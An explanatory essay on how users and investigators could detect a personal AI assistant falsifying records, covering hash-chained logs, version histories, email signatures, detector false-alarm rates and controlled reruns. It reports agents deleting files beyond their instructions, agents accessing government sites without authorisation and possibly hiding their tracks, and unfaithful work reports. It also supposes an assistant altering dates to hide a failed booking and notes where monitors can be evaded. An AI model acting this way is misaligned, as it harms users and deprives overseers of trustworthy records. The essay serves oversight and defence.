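On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned operators of sensitive government systems to check which algorithms they use for signatures, among other things. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the warning's list of algorithms to look for includes 256-bit elliptic curves, which many current signatures use, but not the older method RSA. He concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred RSA and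 a larger curve, so the list might look the same without any new attack.

If Valsorda is right, the damage to logs would be serious but partial. A forger could sign a false root in the calendar service's name. The service could also disown a genuine root by blaming a forger, which would make the user's saved copy less convincing. But hash chains and Merkle trees depend on hash functions, and nothing in the announcements suggests that those functions have failed. The remedy both companies recommend replaces signatures and key-exchange methods but leaves ordinary hash functions in use. A witness who stored the real root last month could still show that a different root presented today is false, even if its signature appears valid.

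Forward integrity could also fail if an attacker recovered the first secret key. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, that key is sent to the trusted machine in an encrypted message. An attacker who copied the message and later broke the encryption could compute every key that followed and rewrite the whole log, even if the old keys had been erased. A log that started this way needs a new key, delivered by a safer method.

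Public ledgers use signatures too. The flight recorder signs each posting with an elliptic curve of the size that worries Valsorda, so a forger might be able to post a false hash in its name. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes a report that money in four bitcoin wallets, unused since the network's first year, was moved to more secure addresses within hours of the NSA's warning. The transfers may have been a precaution and do not show that anyone has forged a signature.

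Operators can act before they know which algorithm has the flaw. They can give their existing roots to several witnesses now, while the signatures are still believable, and sign the roots again with a post-quantum method. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, with RSA or the larger curve as a temporary substitute. Each old root then has a newer signature and witnesses who can confirm its age.

### Unchanged does not mean true or complete

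A tamper-evident log shows that entries have not changed since they were recorded. If the runtime wrongly logged that the user had approved the change to 13 March, the log would preserve that error, and an investigator might trust the entry too much because the log is tamper-evident.

If an action never reaches the recorder, it isn't logged and the chain stays intact. For instance, an assistant might edit the calendar through a web browser when the recorder covers only its calendar tool. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this first among their system's limitations. They suggest that future versions could run the recorder on special hardware that certifies which program is running, so an outsider could check that nobody had switched off or replaced the recorder. The hardware's key could still leak, and an agent might find a route that the hardware doesn't cover.

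A failed check does not prove that anyone tampered with the log. A faulty disk, a badly written backup program, or a user who removes a password they pasted in by mistake can also alter an entry and break the chain. The flight recorder avoids the password problem by encrypting the text of each entry and keeping it outside the chain. The operator can destroy an entry's key to make its text unreadable, and the hashes will still match. But the program can recompute that key from the batch key, so the operator must destroy or replace the batch key as well.

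The log has to be checked automatically. Crosby and Wallach write that "if the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." People who ignore warnings about strange logins are unlikely to compare 32-byte hashes themselves. A phone or browser could check the log in the background and alert the user only when a check fails. The agent must have no control over the checking program, or it could suppress the alert. To recover the original entry, the user would also need a copy of the log from before the change.

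## Finding misleading changes among ordinary edits

A hash chain can show whether anyone has rewritten a log, but someone still has to find the misleading edits the log records. The surest way to check one suspicious date is to compare it with a copy the agent could not change. When an agent makes hundreds of edits a day, nobody can check them all by hand.

### Copies the agent cannot change

Many storage services keep earlier versions of each file. In the supplier case, a user who opened the note's version history would see when "Delivery 3 March" was changed to "Delivery 13 March". Calendars are less likely to offer such a history.

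A version history is an independent copy only if the agent cannot delete it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Code to change only a test copy of some files. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the originals in 103 seconds, along with their Git version history, which was stored on the same computer. Nobody has independently verified this account.

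A folder that synchronises with an online service has a similar weakness, because the service copies deletions too. The investor Nick Davidov let Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, remove temporary files, and it also deleted a folder of family photographs. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, the agent used typed commands, which bypassed the Trash folder, and iCloud had already copied the change. Davidov could restore the photographs because Apple keeps deleted files for 30 days. That may not be enough time to discover a less noticeable change, such as the tenant's false deadline.

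An offline snapshot is a copy of everything at one moment, on a drive that the user then unplugs. The agent can't reach it, and comparing it with the current files reveals deletions as well as changes. But it misses anything created and then changed between two snapshots. If the user wrote down the delivery date on the morning of 20 February and the agent changed it at 10:04, the snapshot from the night before would contain neither date.

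The other party often has a copy too, such as the email in a supplier's sent folder or the organiser's copy of a meeting invitation. Asking for it by phone is safer than emailing, since an assistant that manages the inbox could archive the reply.

File-integrity checkers automate part of the comparison. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford wrote the best-known one, Tripwire, at Purdue University in 1992. It stores a hash of each chosen file, later recomputes the hashes and lists the files that changed. The user must keep the stored hashes where the agent can't replace them. Tripwire suits files that should never change, such as a signed lease, but it would be little use for a note that the user and the assistant edit every day, because it would report the note every day.

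### A law professor's lost notes

In November 2026, Claude accidentally deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of notes and gone to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces the message he found when he came back, in which Claude admitted the deletion and said the files could not be restored.

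Claude was right that the files had been deleted but wrong about whether they could be recovered. Baude later got them back through the online storage service Dropbox, according to PC Format and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Cross adds that the files were recoverable because Claude couldn't reach Dropbox's version history. That is plausible, since Dropbox keeps old versions on its own servers, but Cross gives no source. Cross also notes that nobody has disclosed how Claude got access to the files. If Claude was logged in to Baude's Dropbox account, it might have been able to delete the old versions too.

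Baude knew what to look for because Claude had told him. If an agent had changed one date in the syllabus without telling him, Dropbox might still have kept the old version, but he would have had no reason to open it.

### Checking an email's signature

Many emails carry a digital signature that can help show whether their wording has changed. The sending mail server adds it using a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The server hashes the body, combines that hash with selected headers, such as the sender, subject and date, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which is listed in the internet's directory of domain names.

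Suppose the assistant had changed the date in the supplier's reminder to 13 March. Mail services don't usually let people edit messages they have received, but some let a program delete a message and insert another. The new text would not match the hash in the original signature, and the assistant couldn't make a new signature without the supplier's key. If it left the signature out, the reminder might be the only message from that supplier without one, which would also be a clue.

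In this case, the assistant archived the reminder without altering it, so the reminder's signature would still be valid and checking it would not reveal that the assistant had hidden the message. The signature becomes useful once someone finds the reminder by searching. It shows that the supplier's server sent a message containing the date 3 March, which is better evidence than a note and a calendar entry that the assistant could edit.

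DKIM can't help with a message the agent has deleted, because there is nothing left to check. Some mail has no signature. A signature can also fail for innocent reasons, such as when a mailing list adds a line at the bottom. Some senders sign only the first part of the body, so text can be added after it without invalidating the signature.

The check also gets harder with time. Mail operators replace their keys and often remove the old ones from the directory, and then nobody can verify an old message without a saved copy of the key. The receiving server usually notes in the headers whether the signature was valid on arrival, but an agent that inserts a false message could also add a false note. A separate program could avoid both problems by checking each message as it arrives and storing the key and the result where the agent can't change them.

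### Three false alarms a day

All these checks only work if someone already suspects a particular record. A program could instead examine every edit and flag any that look manipulative. Most of the flags would probably be false alarms, because manipulation is likely to be rare.

A hypothetical agent makes 300 edits a day, of which 1 in 30,000 is manipulative, or about one every 100 days. If a detection program catches 95% of manipulative edits and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, then over 100 days it will raise about 300 false alarms and probably catch the one manipulative edit.

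The share of alarms that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of edits that are manipulative, s is the share of those that the program catches, and f is the share of ordinary edits that it flags. With the figures above, the result is about 0.3%. The user would have three alarms to investigate every day and would go through about 317 for each real one.

Even a program that never missed a manipulative edit would only raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.32% to 0.33%. Reducing false alarms would raise that share much more.

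| Ordinary edits wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 a day | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 2 a week | 3% |
| 0.01% | 1 a month | 24% |
| 0.001% | 1 a year | 76% |

The program could also check fewer edits. Suppose only ten of the 300 daily edits change a date, an amount or a deadline, and these include all the manipulative ones. The original program, with its 1% error rate, would then raise one false alarm every ten days, and about 9% of its alarms would be real. But it would no longer examine archived messages, so it would miss the supplier's reminder.

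*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) illustrates the problem in a setting where threats are less rare. It tested two language models on 381 ordinary computer logs and four that recorded insider threats, meaning people misusing access they legitimately have. Both models found all four threats, but one also flagged slightly more than 10% of the ordinary logs. This produced about 40 false alarms, so only around one in ten of its alarms was real. A model that never raised an alarm would have been right about 99% of the logs.

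### Twenty disputed edits

Several edits together can be convincing evidence that an assistant is misleading the user, even when no single edit is. Suppose the user disputes 20 of the assistant's edits, and at least 18 support one conclusion, such as that deliveries are due later than the user remembers. If each edit independently had an equal chance of supporting either side, 211 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences would have at least 18 edits on that side (190 with exactly 18, 20 with 19 and one with all 20). The probability of this happening by chance is therefore about 0.0002.

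This figure assumes that the edits are independent, but they often aren't. One misread email could lead an assistant to change a note, a calendar entry, a task list and a summary in the same direction. If the 20 edits came from five misreadings, each causing four edits, they would be equivalent to five coin tosses. The probability that all five favour the chosen side would be 1 in 32, or about 0.03.

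Searching many topics also turns up patterns by luck. If an investigator tested 500 topics with 20 disputed edits each, the chance of finding at least one such pattern would be almost 10%, even if the agent were honest. A developer who ran one test on each of a million users would flag about 200 honest agents. The investigator could require at least 19 edits out of 20, which an honest agent would reach on a given topic with a probability of 0.00002, or find a pattern in one month's edits and test it on the next month's.

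The user's own requests can distort the result even more. Someone who dislikes early meetings will keep asking the assistant to move them later, and suppliers probably postpone deliveries more often than they bring them forward. If 80% of honest edits moved something to a later date, the chance that at least 18 out of 20 would do so is about one in five. Users may also be more likely to question an edit that made them late for an appointment than one that made them early, so the disputed edits may lean towards later times.

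An investigator should therefore not assume an even split. It would be better to compare the agent's edits with those the user requested and remembers, or with what a different assistant does with the same mail.

A valid p-value of 0.0002 means that an honest agent would show a pattern at least this strong 0.02% of the time, not that the agent has a 0.02% chance of being honest. If one agent in 10,000 manipulated its user in this way, and every such agent showed the pattern, about two honest agents would show it by chance for each manipulative one.

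### How well detectors work on company networks

Nobody tested the detectors in this part on personal agents. Their developers built them to find dishonest employees, and intruders, on company networks.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used CERT r4.2, a dataset of simulated logins, emails and file activity. The paper describes it as real company data, but Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, explains that it is synthetic. A basic set of rules raised 79.72 false alarms a day. Requiring several kinds of evidence to support each other reduced this to 6.32. Another method raised only 0.42 a day but caught almost nobody, so a low false alarm rate isn't enough to show that a detector works.

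Flynt simulated 51 days at a company where three employees were threats, then had ten language models look for them. Some models raised far more false alarms along the way than others whose final verdicts were equally accurate.

Some attacks in Flynt's simulation have close parallels in a user's records. In one, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in as that person, so the login appears under the victim's name. The weaker models detected the attack but blamed the victim. An agent that edits a calendar through its user's account could cause the same mistake. Another attack lasts three days, so a program that examines each day separately can't see all of it. Detecting a third kind requires noticing that no activity followed a login. Flynt also found that a rule requiring two separate warning signs misses careless employees who leave only one. Such a rule would miss an agent that changed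 a single deadline.

Provenance-based detection traces each change to the program that made it. If a program opens a file, starts a second program and sends data to a website, the system links these events in a graph. Most current systems learn what normal graphs look like and flag anything different.

Researchers often test these systems on recordings of staged attacks from 2018 to 2020 and report very good results. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five systems on data from customers of a large technology company. They measured AUC, the probability that a system rates a random malicious item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. The five systems averaged 61% on one real attack and 57% on another. When normal activity kept changing, three of the five wrongly flagged more than 23% of it.

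Xiao and colleagues also staged an attack on a Windows computer they had set up. The table shows the average of ten runs.

| System | Malicious items found | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus | 1 of 44 | 3 | 97% |
| Kairos | 42 of 44 | 2,821 | 94% |
| Flash | 11 of 44 | 1,123 | 90% |
| Nodlink (processes only) | 22 of 27 | 1,056 | 78% |
| Magic | 32 of 44 | 10,632 | 74% |

Orthrus had the highest AUC but found only one malicious item. This is possible because AUC does not depend on the threshold at which a system raises an alarm. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) points out that an operator cannot tell from a near-perfect score alone how often a system will raise an alarm. Alarms may also be hard to act on. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated such systems in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*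 and found that several detected attacks without giving enough detail for anyone to investigate them.

Personal agents would probably make these problems worse. Xiao and colleagues found that AUC fell by an average of 27% when they trained a detector on one computer and tested it on another, and people's calendars may differ even more than their computers. A detector can also mistake an attack for normal activity if the attacker was there before monitoring began, so an agent that had archived a supplier's reminders since its first day would look normal. The researchers' method cut false alarms from about 25% of normal activity to about 10%, but for an agent making 300 ordinary edits a day, that would still mean about 30 false alarms a day.

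A simpler use of provenance might work better in the supplier case. Most dates that an assistant writes should come from something it read, such as an email or the user's request. A program could search everything the assistant had read before the edit for "13 March". If the date wasn't there, the user would have a good reason to check the edit. This method doesn't require a baseline of normal edits. It would also flag accidental misreadings, which the user would want to know about. But it would miss the archived reminder, and it could raise a false alarm over a date the assistant correctly worked out from "two weeks on Friday".

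### Comparing an agent's report with its work

Researchers have had better results with AI agents that write software. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 agents' reports on their own work. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was unfaithful to the work, and 57 contained three or more. The paper's detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A simpler method found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

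These figures are high partly because unfaithful claims were common in the test. The published scores imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. If only one claim in 30,000 were unfaithful, fewer than one flag in 700 would be correct.

The study examined coding agents' reports on their work rather than changes to anyone's records. The same approach could still help the supplier's customer. If the assistant reported booking the delivery, a program could compare that claim with the log entry showing the booking failed.

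### Planting a decoy

A decoy is a fake record that nobody has an honest reason to use or change, so almost any activity involving it is suspicious. This largely avoids the base-rate problem. In 1987 the astronomer Cliff Stoll filled an account with invented documents about missile defence, which kept an intruder connected long enough for the phone company to trace the call.

Decoys work less well against an agent whose job is to read and tidy everything. A user could put a false appointment in the calendar, write its details on paper and check each week that it hadn't moved. But it would prove nothing if the agent opened the entry, and the agent might delete it because the user had asked it to clean up the calendar.

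A decoy also works only if the agent has a reason to alter it. An assistant that hides failed bookings would probably leave a fake dentist's appointment alone. A better test might be for a friend to pose as a supplier, offer a delivery date and then make the booking fail. The user could then see whether the assistant reports the failure or changes the date. Nobody appears to have measured how well either kind of decoy works on personal agents.

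### When several measurements agree on something false

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it hasn't. This closely resembles the supplier case, where the note and the calendar are like two such measurements because the user relies on both and the assistant changed both.

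The researchers built four sets of examples. The simplest uses short computer programs in which a vault contains a diamond. Some lines of code protect the diamond and others try to steal it. At the end, three measurements check whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a description of the contents. In one example, a robber takes the diamond, but a hard rock remains in the vault and earlier lines have rigged the other two checks, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is safe.

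Another set contains stories about an AI system that has to make a certain profit. In some, the system instead plans to fool the auditor, for example with a forged copy of the bank's website.

A detector must tell real successes from fake ones without any examples labelled as fake. It can learn from simple cases, where the measurements are reliable, and from harder cases, where they may not be. Researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They hoped the model would learn when tampering happens in order to predict well, and that they could find this information in its internal activity.

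One method used disagreements between measurements. If the measurements indicate that the vault holds something hard but nothing shiny, someone may have tried to tamper with them and only partly succeeded. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise such cases from the model's internal activity, then used it to look for tampering where all the measurements agreed. This did better than simple methods on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which asked whether computer programs were correct, none of the new methods clearly helped.

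The researchers compared every method with a detector trained on the right answers, which served as an upper limit. On the diamond examples, no method came close to that limit according to the paper's text, but four did according to its summary table.

This was early work with small models, and Roger and colleagues designed the tampering themselves rather than training an AI system to do it. In a later paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also used internal activity to look for unusual behaviour. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task, and they concluded that the approach might suit only low-stakes uses for now. Neither study tested personal agents.

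A user can't examine a commercial model's internal activity but could still look for incomplete alterations. An agent that changed a date would have to change every copy of it, and it might sometimes change a note but miss the calendar entry or an old draft. A program that listed such mismatches would also find many ordinary mistakes, but those would be worth correcting anyway.

### Why intent is the hardest to establish

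On 1 October 2026, the company Asymmetric Security published an investigation of OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to government websites. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), the agents opened private accounts on a website analytics service, which hid their searches, and created temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents covered their tracks deliberately.

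Both actions could have had a more ordinary purpose. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents were trying to receive registration emails and unlock more features on the services they used. A temporary inbox is a quick way to receive a registration email, and it may delete itself by design. Asymmetric's co-founder Pippa Thompson said only that deliberate concealment was "possible". In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models sometimes tried, without success, to erase or alter their own activity logs in internal tests. That makes concealment more plausible, but it is not evidence of why these agents chose a particular inbox.

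Asymmetric used only public data, so it couldn't read the agents' instructions or reasoning. Researchers who investigated an earlier incident at OpenAI had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They had six days to review this material and relied heavily on AI systems to do it. One of the researchers, Cotra, told Axios that they did not believe an agent had deceived them during the investigation, but had no way to confirm it.

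If an agent repeatedly changed personal records in the same direction, that would be some evidence of purpose, provided that the pattern held up against the objections to the coin-toss calculation. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern continued after the user had corrected the agent. Someone who misreads a supplier's handwriting may do it again, but a misreading doesn't explain why an agent keeps moving a date after the user has twice moved it back. The cause could still be ordinary, such as a false date stored in the agent's memory.

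An investigator would also ask who benefits. In the supplier case, the false date hides a failed booking, so the assistant's work looks better than it was. In the lease case, the landlord benefits when the tenant stays, so the investigator should look for instructions hidden in the landlord's emails. Benefit alone is weak evidence, because almost any wrong date will suit somebody, so the investigator should also compare the assistant's other mistakes. If it sometimes reports successful bookings as failures, it may just be careless, but carelessness is a poor explanation if its mistakes nearly always hide failures and never invent them.

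### Running the same day again

Controlled reruns could provide better evidence than either of these. An investigator would restore the user's notes, calendar, mail and the assistant's memory to how they were on the morning of 20 February, and replace the supplier's website with an imitation. The investigator would then give the assistant the same request 100 times, making the booking fail in half of the runs and succeed in the rest.

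If the assistant had simply misread the supplier's offer, it should write 13 March about equally often whether or not the booking failed, since the offer is the same. Suppose it wrote the false date in 12 of the 50 runs with a failed booking and in none of the others. If the failure made no difference, all 12 would fall in the failed-booking runs by chance only about once in 9,000 experiments.

That would show that the failure led to the false date, but not that the assistant was hiding the failure, because a failed booking also adds steps and so more chances for an honest mistake. The investigator could add a third group, in which the booking fails but the user has already seen the error message. A confused assistant should still sometimes write the wrong date in this group. If the assistant stopped doing so when the user already knew about the failure, concealment would be the better explanation.

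Reruns can also help find who gave the instruction. If the false date disappears when the investigator reruns the task without a particular email or stored memory, that item probably caused it. The same method could test whether the false date came from an order by an employer or partner who set up the assistant.

Most users couldn't run such an experiment, but a developer could if the user agreed to share the records. The developer would need the same version of the model and the same settings, and may have replaced both since February. The agent might also recognise that the website is an imitation and behave better than it did originally. A negative result would prove little about rare behaviour. If the agent falsifies a date in only one of every 1,000 failed bookings, there is a 95% chance that it won't do so in any of 50 reruns.
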